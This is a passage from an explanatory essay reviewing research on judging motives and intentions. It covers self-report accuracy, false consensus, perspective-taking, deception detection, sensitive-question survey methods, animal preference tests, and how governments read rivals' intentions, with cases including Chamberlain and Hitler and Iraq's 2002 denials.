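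The correlation between the weights people reported and the weights fitted to their choices averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films. About half of those choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the averages without such people were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The correlations were 0.71, 0.80 and 0.42 for just the three attributes that mattered most to each person, so people were not simply remembering which attributes they had ignored.

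People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. They read descriptions of the three shortcuts and said which ones they had used. In the studies of homes, 35% and 36% got all three right, and in the study of films 47% did. Guessing would get all three right about 17% of the time. Individuals' accuracy about both weights and methods ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance. People who rated themselves as insightful were no more accurate than others, so a target's claim to know herself well is weak evidence that she does.

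The other two studies added observers, who each saw all of one person's choices and tried to report that person's weights and shortcuts. Only the observers earned extra money for accuracy, but the people who had made the choices still did better. Their average correlation was higher than the observers' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films, and they were 24% to 35% more likely to identify the whole method correctly.

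This is a much harder test than Nisbett and Bellows's, because the observers had seen everything that the choosers did. It still doesn't prove that the choosers were observing their own thinking directly. They also knew their own histories, and someone who knows she hates small flats can guess that she gave size a high weight. If this were the explanation, observers who resembled the chooser should have done better than other observers, and choosers with more experience of renting homes or picking films should have been more accurate. Morris and colleagues found neither. They suggest a more decisive experiment that would use subtle visual cues to change how people choose, then test whether those people could report the change.

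The results surprised specialists. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the outcome. The scientists expected an average correlation of 0.44 for the weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty gave the lowest average prediction, 0.32. The scientists' average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

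The fitted weights depend on an assumption about how people turn preferences into choices, as any inference from behaviour must. If that assumption is wrong, it probably makes people look less accurate than they are, since there is no obvious reason why their reports should match weights from a mistaken model. Morris and colleagues therefore regard their figures as lower bounds on people's accuracy.

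### Selfish and generous motives

In *Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection*, participants' reports tracked their choices better than observers' guesses did. The paper also covered prosocial motives, meaning the wish for other people to do well, which matter more to self-image than everyday preferences, such as caring about kitchens. Two of its experiments compared reports about these motives with reports about outcomes that have little to do with self-image. Two others changed people's social preferences partway through, and their reports changed accordingly. This is hard to explain if people only describe themselves using fixed theories about what everyone wants.

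The experiments also revealed a bias. People whose motives differed from their own standards tended to misreport how prosocial they were.

A strong correlation doesn't rule out a serious bias of this kind. Suppose four people's real concern for others is 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a ten-point scale. If each person's report is 2 points too high, the correlation between their reports and the truth is still a perfect 1. If only the less generous two exaggerate, and the four report 5, 5, 6 and 8, the correlation is still 0.91, although the least generous person has more than doubled her score. An observer could use these reports to pick out the most generous person but would badly overestimate the least generous one.

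The colleague who gave up her weekend may therefore be least reliable in the case that matters most to her manager. If she wants the credit and sees nothing wrong with that, she has little reason to distort her answer, but she probably has more if she thinks she shouldn't want it.

### Unnoticed influences and deliberate reasons

A person can know what she was trying to get and still be wrong about what affected her choice. In the studies of homes, Morris and colleagues shuffled which home appeared on which side of the screen. Someone who slightly preferred the right-hand side could have accurately reported how much weight she gave to size and traffic without noticing that preference, and the researchers would not have asked her about it. In the early experiments, researchers did ask about influences like this, which few people would consider a reason for choosing anything.

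Nisbett and Wilson already knew that stockbrokers and clinical psychologists could say, at least roughly, how much weight they had given different pieces of information. They thought these experts were repeating rules learned in training, and predicted that other people would describe the experts' weights equally well. But people aren't trained to choose films, and the choosers in Morris and colleagues' study still described their own weights more accurately than observers did.

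The early experiments also cast less doubt on reports about motives than they seem to, because a motive is a goal and many causes of behaviour are not. The shoppers presumably wanted the best stockings and could have truthfully said so, but they were wrong about why one pair seemed best. In 1977, Nisbett and Wilson themselves accepted that people know a good deal about their own plans and evaluations, and that someone may know whether she was pursuing a particular intention when an observer would not.

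However, an unnoticed influence may sometimes reveal a motive. Latané and Darley found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. They asked participants about this "subtly, directly, tactfully, bluntly", and the participants always denied that the other people had affected them. If some held back for fear of looking foolish, they had overlooked one of their own motives. Similarly, the colleague can probably say how much she weighed the deadline against her free time, but she may not know whether she would have offered if her manager had been out of the room. Someone who had watched her both with and without her manager present might know better.

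### Lasting and shameful motives

Morris and colleagues warn that people may weigh attributes differently when renting a real home than when choosing from a table, and that they may be less aware of attributes nobody has listed for them. Laboratory choices also take place in one sitting, while a lasting goal, such as a wish for recognition, can affect choices made years apart. To describe such a goal, a person has to generalise from memories of many occasions, and Ericsson and Simon expect people to fill the gaps in those memories by guessing. No experiment of this kind has a record of those years to check the answer against. The reports in these experiments also concern only choices that people have already made. How well people can predict what they will do is a separate question, since they often fail to carry out their intentions.

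Shame can also make self-reports less reliable. *Self-Knowledge* distinguishes between what people can't know because of how the mind is built and what they keep out of awareness because it would be unpleasant to know. People choosing between imaginary homes have almost nothing to hide from themselves. Morris and colleagues note that in choices involving other people, someone may prefer not to know about her own prejudices, or may know about them and not want to say so. Researchers can't tell from a self-report which is happening, and accurate reports about choosing homes are weak evidence that people would report envy or spite accurately. Giving people a shameful motive at random and then asking them about it would help, but researchers can hardly do that, although they have tried a similar design on language models.

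## Experiments on how well people judge the motives of others

An observer who doubts a colleague's account of her motives can use his own judgement of her instead. Psychologists have run many experiments on how well people judge others, but few on how well they judge motives, because researchers rarely have a record of what someone's motive was. The experiments have mostly scored guesses about other people's choices, opinions and honesty, which are easier to check.

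### How far people project

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". The students could refuse without losing course credit, and 60% agreed. Those who agreed estimated that 62% of other students would do the same, while those who refused estimated 33%. The same pattern appeared in questionnaires about everyday tastes. Students who preferred brown bread estimated that 52% of students shared their preference, while those who preferred white bread estimated that 37% preferred brown.

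The students also judged the personalities of two people, one who had supposedly worn the sign and one who had supposedly refused. Students who had refused to wear it drew much stronger conclusions about the wearer than about the person who refused. Those who had agreed drew slightly stronger conclusions about the person who refused. People seem to take a choice as a sign of character when they wouldn't make it themselves, but as a normal response to the situation when they would. A teammate who would never give up a weekend may therefore draw stronger conclusions about his colleague's character from the offer than a teammate who often does.

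The difference in estimates is a solid finding. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) describes a 1985 analysis by Mullen and colleagues that pooled 115 tests and found a moderate effect. The replication atlas of FORRT, an open-science organisation, lists a successful replication from 2018. But the difference doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly, because the sandwich-board estimates are close to the 2/3 and 1/3 that people could reasonably reach from their own case alone.

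Krueger and Clement therefore gave people better evidence to see whether they would use it. They described the sandwich-board study to 222 students and eventually told them that 20 randomly chosen participants had all agreed to wear the sign. By the earlier formula, a student who would have refused should then estimate that 91% of participants agreed (21/23), and one who would have agreed should estimate 96% (22/23). The students' average estimates were 52% and 67%. Their own choice affected their estimates more than three times as much as it should have, and the 20 other people's choices affected them far too little. A separate group who imagined drawing 20 blue chips in a row from an urn estimated that 84% of the chips were blue, which is also too low but much closer to the right answer.

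In another of their experiments, students estimated how many people would agree that criticism hurts them terribly, after learning how one randomly chosen student had answered. Their own answer moved their estimates by 21 percentage points and the other student's answer moved them by 10, though each was only one person's answer. The students expected the other student to assume that people shared his or her views, but made little correction for doing the same themselves.

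Krueger and Clement also tried warning students about the bias and showing them the true figure after every estimate, but neither removed it. Although the students relied too much on their own answers, they would have done no better without projection, because they had little other useful information. Their estimates for 40 personality statements correlated with the true figures at only 0.07, and the correlation fell to almost nothing once the researchers had statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

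Projecting one's own attitudes onto other people works better when those people are closer to the observer. *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy* (Hoch, 1987) reports an experiment in which people predicted the attitudes of the average married American consumer, of their fellow graduate students or of their own spouse. Of those predicting consumers, 63% relied too heavily on their own attitudes, compared with 24% of those predicting a spouse. Most people in the study would have been more accurate if they had projected more. Those predicting a spouse would have done better by giving their own answer every time.

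Assuming that other people share your preferences is not always the best way to predict them. Scheibehenne, Mata and Todd (2010), in *Older but not wiser*, asked 38 young couples and 20 older ones to predict each other's ratings of 118 unfamiliar dishes, films and kitchen designs on a four-point scale. Participants were right 40% of the time, against 25% for guessing, but believed they were right 62% of the time. Partners gave the same rating to only about 35% of the items, so participants would have done worse if they had always predicted their own rating.

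The older couples, who had been together for 41 years on average, predicted each other's tastes less accurately than the young couples, who had been together for two. The gap came from items on which the partners disagreed. On those items, the older people predicted that their partner would share their own taste 48% of the time, compared with 37% for the young, and were right about as often as if they had guessed. The study shows that decades together need not make people more accurate or less confident. It can't show that long acquaintance makes them less accurate, because older couples differ from young ones in more than the length of the relationship.

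### Imagining the other person, or asking

People who project too much onto others are usually advised to imagine being the other person. In *Perspective Mistaking*, Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018) described several tests of how well people understand others to 336 people and asked whether following this advice would improve the scores. About 68% thought it would, and 16% thought it would lower them.

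Eyal and colleagues then ran 25 experiments. In the first 15, people looked at pictures or short videos of strangers and tried to name an emotion from a face, a posture or a pair of eyes, tell real smiles from fake ones, or spot lies. In the next nine, they predicted what a partner or new acquaintance would think of activities, films, sexist jokes, art and various opinions, or how the other person saw a job appraisal they had just acted out together. The researchers told some participants to take the other person's perspective and gave others no special advice.

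Across 25 experiments, people who followed the instruction were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. They took longer and reported more effort in the first 15 experiments, so they had evidently tried. They also relied less on their own view, at least in a test where they had to ignore something they knew but a character in a story didn't. But what they relied on instead didn't make them more accurate. The instruction slightly lowered people's confidence in their judgments of strangers in pictures and videos, but had no reliable effect on their confidence when they made predictions about someone they had met.

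Eyal and colleagues point out that the task required even the participants without instructions to think about someone else's mind. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about people who never consider the other person at all. They do suggest that an observer already wondering about a colleague's motives won't learn much by trying harder to imagine them.

The last experiment compared imagining a partner's perspective with asking the partner questions, using 104 couples who had been together for ten years on average. One partner predicted how the other would rate 20 statements, such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris", on a seven-point scale. Before predicting, some spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life from the partner's point of view. Others spent five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements, without using the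 scale.

| What the predictor did first | Predictions exactly right, out of 20 | Predictions they thought were exactly right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing special | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements (two groups) | 6.4 and 7.4 | 13.5 and 14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone guessing at random would get about 3 right. Asking about every statement nearly doubled the score, but people who asked about only half of them did no better than anyone else on the other half. The statements came from a survey designed so that an answer to one would reveal little about the rest. An observer who asked about related matters might infer more about what they hadn't asked.

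People who had asked were hardly more confident than people who hadn't, and people's confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy. Epley and Eyal (2019), in *Through a looking glass, darkly*, conclude that asking is the most widely effective way to understand another mind, and that people undervalue it because they can't tell which of their methods are working.

People often ask little about what others think or feel, even when they can. In the first study of *The Benefits and Obstacles to Perspective Getting* (2021), 46 students predicted how happy a partner would be with various divisions of money. They could message the partner at any time, but only 12 asked anything relevant. In a later study about attitudes, 70% asked something, but only 12.5% asked thoroughly, and confident people were less likely to ask. Telling people that asking was the best strategy made no difference. Asking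 was associated with better predictions in two of the three studies, but not in the one about money, where students could easily guess the answer from their own reactions.

The design of the couples' experiment favours asking in two ways that matter for motives. First, the researchers scored each prediction against what the partner later said, so they were using one self-report to predict another. If a man wrongly believes that he would enjoy a year in Paris, and his wife believes him, her prediction is scored as correct. Second, the partners had little to gain by lying about such preferences, whereas the colleague who may be after a promotion could gain by hiding it.

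### Targets with a reason to lie

In one of the 25 experiments, people watched ten videos in which someone answered a question, such as what their happiest childhood memory was, and half of the answers were lies. On average, viewers without special instructions judged 4.9 of the ten correctly and those who imagined being the speaker judged 4.8, about what they would have got by guessing. Both groups thought they had got between six and seven right.

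*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled results from 206 documents and 24,483 judges who had no training or equipment. The judges were right 54% of the time, recognising 61% of true statements as true and 47% of lies as lies. People whose work involves catching liars, such as police officers, did no better than others.

Observers think that 47% of liars and 39% of honest people are lying, so the likelihood ratio for that impression is 0.47 ÷ 0.39, or 1.2. If an observer at first thought the colleague was as likely to be lying as not, a feeling that she is lying should raise the probability only to 55%. Bond and DePaulo found that people who badly want to be believed look more deceptive, whether or not they are telling the truth, so a sincere colleague who cares a great deal about the next project could look like a liar.

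The judges believed more than half of what they heard, including lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains this in *Truth-Default Theory* (2014), arguing that people believe what others say without considering whether it is true until something prompts them to, such as an obvious motive for lying, a contradiction with known facts or a warning from somebody else. Levine thinks this habit serves people well because most statements are honest. In a survey of 1,000 American adults that he ran with Serota and Boster, 60% said they had told no lies in the past day, and about 5% accounted for nearly half of all the lies reported. The survey relied on people to report their own lies, so they may have told more than they admitted.

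When lies are rare, believing everyone is more accurate than trying to spot the liars. Suppose one statement in ten is a lie. Someone who believes everything is right 90% of the time. Bond and DePaulo found that people correctly judge 61% of true statements and 47% of lies. Someone with that accuracy would be right only 60% of the time (0.9 × 61% + 0.1 × 47%), because he disbelieves so many honest people. But lies are probably more common when a promotion depends on the answer, which is also when the observer most wants to know the truth.

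### Questions that lead to checkable answers

Levine thinks people seldom catch lies by watching the speaker. They usually find out afterwards, from documents, other people or a confession. Some interview methods try to bring such evidence into the conversation.

In the strategic use of evidence, an interviewer withholds what she already knows until the suspect has given an account. Suppose a wallet has disappeared from a briefcase that has the suspect's fingerprints on it. The interviewer asks the suspect to describe what happened, then asks questions that would give an innocent person every chance to explain the fingerprints, and only then reveals the evidence. Innocent people tend to mention the briefcase, because they have no reason to avoid it. Guilty people tend to leave it out or deny touching it, and so contradict the evidence. In *Strategic Use of Evidence During Police Interviews*,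 Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues (2006) had 82 police trainees each question a student who had either committed a staged theft or not. Trainees who had learned the method judged 85% of the students correctly, compared with 56% for the others.

An interviewer with no evidence can look for details that she could check later. Nahari, Vrij and Fisher (2014), in *Exploiting Liars' Verbal Strategies*, reasoned that liars want to give plenty of detail to sound honest but don't want anyone to check it. Liars can therefore offer details that nobody can verify, such as what they were thinking on a walk, where an honest person might mention a friend they met or a card payment. In their study, honest people gave more checkable details than liars. The overall amount of detail can also help. Verschuere and colleagues (2023), in *The Use-the-Best Heuristic Facilitates Deception Detection*, found in nine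 studies that people who judged statements by intuition did no better than chance, while people told to consider only how detailed a statement was consistently did better.

Intentions seem harder to check because the act hasn't happened yet, so Sooniste, Granhag and colleagues (2013), in *True and False Intentions*, asked about planning that had already happened. Some participants planned a staged crime and prepared an innocent cover story, while others planned a harmless errand. The researchers stopped them all before they could act. Liars had expected questions about what they were going to do and answered them well. They were less prepared for questions about how they had planned it, which honest participants answered more fully. Clemens, Granhag and Strömwall (2011), in *Eliciting Cues to False Intent*, held back evidence about participants' preparations, as had been done with past crimes,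 and liars again tended to contradict it.

These effects may be smaller outside the laboratory. Luke (2019), in *Lessons From Pinocchio*, argues that published research may greatly exaggerate the signs of lying, since many studies are small and striking results are easier to publish. Liars who know the methods can also prepare for them. And most of these studies tested lies about acts rather than motives. The colleague really intends to work on Saturday whether she wants credit or wants the project to succeed, so she could describe her plans in full either way. To use these methods to judge her motive, the manager would need a checkable fact that bears on it. For example, if he knew that before volunteering she had asked whose names would go on the report, he could ask how she came to offer and see whether she mentioned that question.

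Researchers have also tried to use projection to learn what people won't admit. People who do something tend to think it common, so their answers about others may reveal their own behavior. *Innovative Techniques for Estimating Illegal Activities in a Human-Wildlife-Management Conflict* describes asking farmers how many in every 100 had killed badgers in the past year, on the expectation that those who had done it would give higher figures. In *Reconstructing individual responses to direct questions*, people gave estimates 1.2 standard deviations higher for statements they accepted about themselves than for statements they rejected. This large difference exaggerates how much an estimate reveals, because the list mixed ordinary statements with bizarre ones, and people would rate the ordinary ones as more common whatever they said about themselves. A manager who asks the colleague how many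 volunteers are after credit will also hear her honest opinion of her coworkers, which may have nothing to do with her own motives.

### A target that cannot speak

An animal can't answer questions, and human preferences are a poor guide to what it wants. Someone designing a cage for a mink might add toys or a second nest because these would appeal to a person or a dog. Mason, Cooper and Clarebrough (2001), in *Frustrations of Fur-Farmed Mink*, measured what mink wanted by making them work for it. They gave 16 farmed mink access to seven compartments. Six contained a pool of water, a raised platform, a tunnel, toys, unfamiliar objects or an alternative nest, and the seventh was empty, to show how hard a mink would work just to enter another space. Mink had to push open a door to enter each compartment, and the researchers gradually added weights to the doors.

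Researchers vary the weight of the doors because the number of visits alone can be misleading. Suppose a mink enters both the pool and the toy compartment 20 times a day when the doors are light. With heavy doors, it still makes 18 trips to the pool but only 5 to the toys, which shows that it values the pool more. Economists measure people's demand for goods in much the same way. Researchers can also record the heaviest door an animal will open for each thing and compare it with the heaviest it will open for food, which every animal needs.

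The mink worked hardest to reach the pool. The researchers then shut them out of some of the resources for a day at a time and measured cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, in their urine. Cortisol rose about as much when the mink lost the pool as when they lost their food, but it didn't rise when they lost the extra nest or the empty compartment. The cortisol results are useful support because they don't depend on how the mink pushed the doors.

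Testing what a mink will give up to get something measures its goal almost by definition. The researcher doesn't need to resemble the mink or imagine being one. The mink also has no reason to mislead her, because it doesn't know that anyone is drawing conclusions from which doors it opens. People often know that others are judging their motives from what they do, so a colleague who wants to look selfless might make real sacrifices to keep up the appearance.

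The test still relies on assumptions about how wanting something leads to effort. An animal may keep working for something out of habit, as a rat may work for a drug that harms it, so great effort doesn't prove that the thing is good for the animal. Weighted doors can also distort comparisons if the mink responds to a heavy door by visiting less often and staying longer. That pattern suits a nest better than a new object the mink only looks at briefly. The results cover only what the researchers offered, and a mink might have worked harder for something else.

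The effort the mink made to reach the pool also doesn't show why they wanted it. Wild mink hunt in and around water, so the farmed ones may have been looking for prey, or they may have wanted to swim or cool down. Researchers could test these explanations separately by offering shallow water, cold air or a dry place to hunt, each behind its own door. It would be harder to learn whether a mink that has never had a pool misses one, because a mink has to use a pool before it can show how hard it would work to reach it.

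## Stated intentions compared with what people and governments did

People often announce their intentions well before they act, so an observer can compare what they said with what they did. Psychologists and economists have made this comparison for exercise, shopping and voting, and historians have made it for governments that promised peace.

### How often people do what they intend

In 2002, Paschal Sheeran pooled earlier research and found an average correlation of 0.53 between people's intentions and their later behaviour. McDermott (2016) notes that intentions therefore account for 28% of the variation in what people do. Habit may explain part of this correlation. Someone who runs every Saturday will say she intends to run next Saturday, and she will probably do so even if the intention adds nothing to the habit.

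*Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) reviews 47 experiments that tested how intentions affect behaviour by strengthening the intentions of randomly chosen participants but not of the rest. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but behaviour by only 0.36. If intentions and behaviour both follow a bell curve, the typical treated person had a stronger intention than 75% of untreated people but acted on it more than only 64% of them did. The gap seems to be wider for exercise. Rhodes and Dickau (2012) found that treatments that raised intentions by 0.45 standard deviations raised exercise by only 0.15.

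Most of the gap between intentions and actions comes from people who say they will act and then don't. Prestwich (2015) describes how Orbell and Sheeran sorted people by whether they intended to act and whether they acted. In Sheeran's 2002 review, a median of 47% of those who intended to act failed to do so, while only 7% of those who didn't intend to act did so anyway. A manager therefore has more reason to trust a colleague who says she won't work on Saturday than one who says she will.

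### Broken intentions and false reports

Suppose the colleague says she will work on Saturday and doesn't turn up. She may never have meant to come, or she may have meant to and then changed her mind, overslept or had to look after a sick child. We can't tell from her absence alone whether her answer was false when she gave it.

Evidence from before the act can help. If she had booked a babysitter, she probably meant to come. The manager could also ask her again on Friday evening, since a change of intention by then can't show that her first answer was a lie.

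Another way to test stated intentions is to give people help that would be useful only if they meant what they said. Milne, Orbell and Sheeran (2002) did this with 248 students. Some read about how exercise prevents heart disease, which strengthened their intention to exercise, but only 35% of them exercised in the following week, compared with 38% of those who didn't read the material. Others read the same material and also wrote down when and where they would exercise, and 91% of them did. Choosing a time and place shouldn't make much difference to someone who doesn't intend to exercise, so most of the students who failed to exercise had probably not lied about wanting to. However, the students reported their own exercise, and those who had written down a plan may have been more embarrassed to admit that they hadn't followed it, which weakens the evidence.

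Asking people what they intend to do can also change their behavior. Researchers have found that people become slightly more likely to do some things, such as giving blood, after someone asks whether they will. An observer who compares people's answers with what they later do may therefore be partly measuring the effect of asking.

### What people say they would pay

Economists face the same difficulty when they ask what people would pay for something that isn't on sale, such as a cleaner river. To test the answers, they compare what one group says it would pay with what a similar group pays when the money is real. In an experiment by Cummings, Harrison and Rutström (1995), 41% of people asked said they would buy an electric juicer at a given price, but only 11% of those given a real offer bought one.

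The difference between what people say they would pay and what they actually pay is called hypothetical bias. Murphy and colleagues (2005) pooled 28 studies and found that the median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35. The mean was 2.6, because a few ratios were very large. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020) looked only at consumer goods and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21% on average. People are probably more accurate about goods they often buy than about public projects they have never had to pay for.

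Some of this exaggeration may be strategic. If saying yes makes a cleaner river more likely and nobody will collect the money, anyone who would like a cleaner river gains by saying yes. But nobody gains by claiming she would buy a juicer, so people must also misjudge what they would do. They may think about whether they would like a juicer and forget what else they could do with the money.

People seem to know, to some extent, which of their stated intentions they would act on. Champ and colleagues (1997) asked people whether they would donate to remove old roads near the Grand Canyon, and how certain they were on a scale of 1 to 10. When the researchers counted only yes answers given with a certainty of 10, the share of donors was close to the share in a group that could actually donate. Confidence was a poor guide in the laboratory tests of self-knowledge, but people in those tests were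 rating their insight into themselves rather than one particular prediction.

### A vote that people would not admit to

In November 2011, Mississippi voted on a constitutional amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that 44% of likely voters planned to oppose it and 11% were undecided, but 57.6% voted against it. Even if every undecided voter had opposed it, opposition would have reached only 55%. Unless the poll's sample was unrepresentative, some people who had said they would support the amendment must have misled the pollsters or switched sides overnight. Asking people about something they have already done rules out the possibility that they changed their minds between answering and acting.

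Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, later telephoned 2,655 people whom state records listed as having voted. In the 19 counties where they lived, the official count was 65.3% against the amendment. When interviewers asked directly, only 30% said they had voted no, while 45% said they had voted yes. Another 5% said they hadn't voted, and 19% refused to answer or said they didn't know.

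The researchers also tried three indirect methods, which hide each person's answer but let a researcher estimate the share of people who did something.

In a list experiment, people say how many things on a list they have done, but not which. Half the sample heard four items, such as discussing politics with friends and paying dues to a union. The other half heard the same four plus "voted yes" on the amendment. The first group reported 1.54 items on average and the second 2.11. The extra item must account for the difference of 0.56, so about 56% had voted yes and 44% no.

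An endorsement experiment estimates the vote without asking people how they voted. Interviewers asked people for their opinion of the governor, Phil Bryant, after telling half of them that he had campaigned for the amendment. If hearing this makes people like him less, they presumably oppose the amendment. About 63% of those who heard it had a favourable opinion of him, compared with 67% of the rest. A statistical model turns this small difference into an estimate of the vote, so the result depends heavily on the model.

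In randomised response, each person tosses a coin in private. They answer "yes" if the coin lands on heads or if they voted yes, and "no" otherwise. A "yes" then gives nothing away, because the coin may have caused it. If *q* is the share who voted yes, then

*share answering "yes" = ½ + ½q*

Of those who answered, 68.5% said "yes", so *q* is 37% and the share who voted no is 63%, very close to the official figure. Rosenfeld and colleagues also estimated the "no" vote in each county and averaged the errors, after weighting the answers to make the sample more representative:

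| Method | Average error in the "no" vote | Share who gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 24 points too low | 19% |
| List experiment | 15 points too low | 2% |
| Endorsement experiment | 7 points too high | Under 1% |
| Randomised response | 4 points too high | 13% |

Only about 5% of the people the interviewers tried to reach took part, and those who did may have been unusual. But the coin-toss answers came from the same sample and were nearly right, so an unusual sample can't explain most of the error in the direct answers. Many people must have misreported their vote when asked directly.

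The coin method has its own problems. When the interviewers asked how a practice toss had landed, 65% of those who answered said heads, so some people probably hadn't tossed a coin or had lied about the result. On one assumption about what those people did, the estimate of the "no" vote falls to 55%, which is still much better than the estimate from the direct question. The method also needs nearly four times as many respondents to match the precision of honest direct answers, because *q* is twice the "yes" share minus 1, which doubles any chance error in that share.

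The researchers chose counties where they expected people to hide their votes, so direct questions probably get more accurate answers on most other subjects. The indirect methods measure groups, so they can't show how any one person voted.

### Whether governments can know each other's plans

Governments can't survey one another anonymously, and they have much stronger reasons to mislead than a voter answering a telephone poll. Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, argues that the most powerful states can never be confident that their rivals have peaceful intentions, meaning no plans to threaten or use force. He also makes this argument in a policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course* (2015).

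Only a handful of people know a state's military plans, and they can lie about them. Other governments must rely on indirect evidence, and Rosato thinks all of it is poor. A state's goals are hard to establish. Historians who have read the documents still argue about whether Imperial Germany wanted security or control of Europe. Knowing a state's goals is also little help in predicting its plans, because a state that only wants to be safe may decide to attack its rivals first. He thinks democracies are no more peaceful than other states. States could show that they are peaceful by disarming, but they rarely do because it would leave them exposed. Most also need a mix of weapons that could be used for attack or defence.

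Peaceful states have reasons to hide their intentions too, because looking aggressive may deter an attack. Even an observer who correctly reads a government's present intentions can be wrong about what it will do later, because a state that is peaceful today may have a different leader in ten years.

In *Correspondence*, Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato's article. The four scholars who replied had each earlier defended some kind of evidence that he rejects. Charles Glaser had argued that a state's decisions about arms can reveal its motives. Andrew Kydd had argued that a peaceful state can prove itself with costly signals, such as concessions that an aggressive state would find too dangerous. Mark Haas had studied how Soviet political reforms changed the minds of American leaders, and John Owen had argued that liberal states trust others that they regard as liberal.

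In *Against Optimism*, a chapter of a later book, Rosato also discusses the claim that several weak clues can add up to a dependable one. Bayes' rule shows when this would work. Suppose a government seems equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and each of five clues is 1.5 times as likely to come from a peaceful one. If the clues are independent, together they multiply the odds by 1.5⁵, or 7.6, and raise the probability that the government is peaceful to 88%. But an aggressive government that wants to look peaceful would try to produce all five, and then they might be little better evidence than one. Even if the 88% is right, it may not be enough to risk a country's survival on, but it is much better than knowing nothing. Rosato's argument is more convincing against certainty than against estimates of this kind.

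Scholars have recently disagreed about how much China's stated intentions reveal about its goals. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, examined 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by China's leader, Xi Jinping, and concluded that China's aims are limited and mostly domestic. One of the phrases they analysed was "no intention to replace the United States". In *Correspondence* (Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues, 2026), Ghiselli and Hall object that counting how often a term appears can miss important evidence, because Chinese officials usually attack the United States through euphemisms. Another letter points out that China has taken more risks as it has grown stronger, even if its goals are the same. A government with larger aims would also repeat the denial just as often, so the denial doesn't show that China's aims are limited.

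### What Chamberlain believed about Hitler

*In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) uses more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how governments judge their rivals' intentions. It covers British views of Nazi Germany in the 1930s and American views of the Soviet Union during the Carter and Reagan presidencies. In all three cases, leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and their own theories of how the other side behaved, while intelligence services based their judgments mostly on counts of weapons.

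Robert Vansittart, a senior official at the British Foreign Office, had concluded by 1934 from Hitler's writings, public statements by German officials, and German broadcasts that Hitler meant to expand into Eastern Europe. Neville Chamberlain, who became prime minister in 1937, thought Germany's aims were limited. He did not change his mind when Germany took over Austria in March 1938. He reasoned that Hitler wanted to unite all Germans, and that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not serve that purpose because most people there were not German.

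In September 1938, during the crisis over the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia, Chamberlain met Hitler three times. Hitler assured him that he did not want the rest of the country. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man who "could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of Chamberlain's ministers were sceptical and pointed to promises Hitler had already broken. In March 1939, German troops occupied what was left of the Czech lands, and Chamberlain concluded that he could no longer trust any assurance from the Nazi leaders.

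Chamberlain reasoned better about Hitler's acts than his reputation suggests. Taking Austria and the Sudetenland fitted both a wish to unite Germans and a wish to dominate Europe, so neither act was good evidence of which goal Hitler had. Occupying Prague fitted only the wish to dominate, and Chamberlain's foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, remarked that Germany had never before used such methods against non-Germans. Chamberlain erred by relying on a private promise to decide between the two goals, because Hitler would have made that promise in either case.

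Britain's military chiefs judged Germany's intentions mainly by the state of its army. In April 1938 they estimated that the army would not be ready for war before January 1942. The British military attaché in Berlin came much closer in November, when he predicted war in the autumn of 1939 because the German army would then be at its most efficient. Yarhi-Milo warns against drawing firm conclusions about British intelligence from these reports, because judging political aims was the Foreign Office's job.

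Personal impressions also shaped Reagan's view of the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. After four summits, and after Soviet troops had begun to leave Afghanistan, Reagan considered him a friend and thought that Soviet aims had changed. American intelligence agencies, which were still watching Soviet weapons, did not revise their view until mid-1989. Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's former defence secretary, never did. Carter's advisers had similarly disagreed about the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. His secretary of state considered it mainly defensive, while his national security adviser considered it part of a plan to expand. Even when a government's actions require sacrifice, observers interpret them using what they already believe.

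### Iraq's true denials

Before invading Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain made the opposite mistake to Chamberlain's by disbelieving a true denial. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United Nations had ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and to admit inspectors. Iraq hid a good deal from them, and until 1995 it denied ever having had a biological weapons programme. In December 2002 it submitted a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it no longer had any banned weapons, and its president, Saddam Hussein, repeated this on British television two months later. American intelligence agencies had already concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme.

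The Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion, reported in 2004 that the country had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The team found some old chemical shells but no stockpiles, and no sign that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

The group also tried to explain why Iraq had been so unconvincing even though it did not have these weapons. Saddam Hussein wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, so he had to show that the weapons were gone. But he also wanted Iran, which he saw as his main enemy, to think that he might still have them. Any proof that fully convinced the United Nations would also have shown Iran that he had none. According to the group, he surprised some of his generals in late 2002 when he told them that there were no such weapons.

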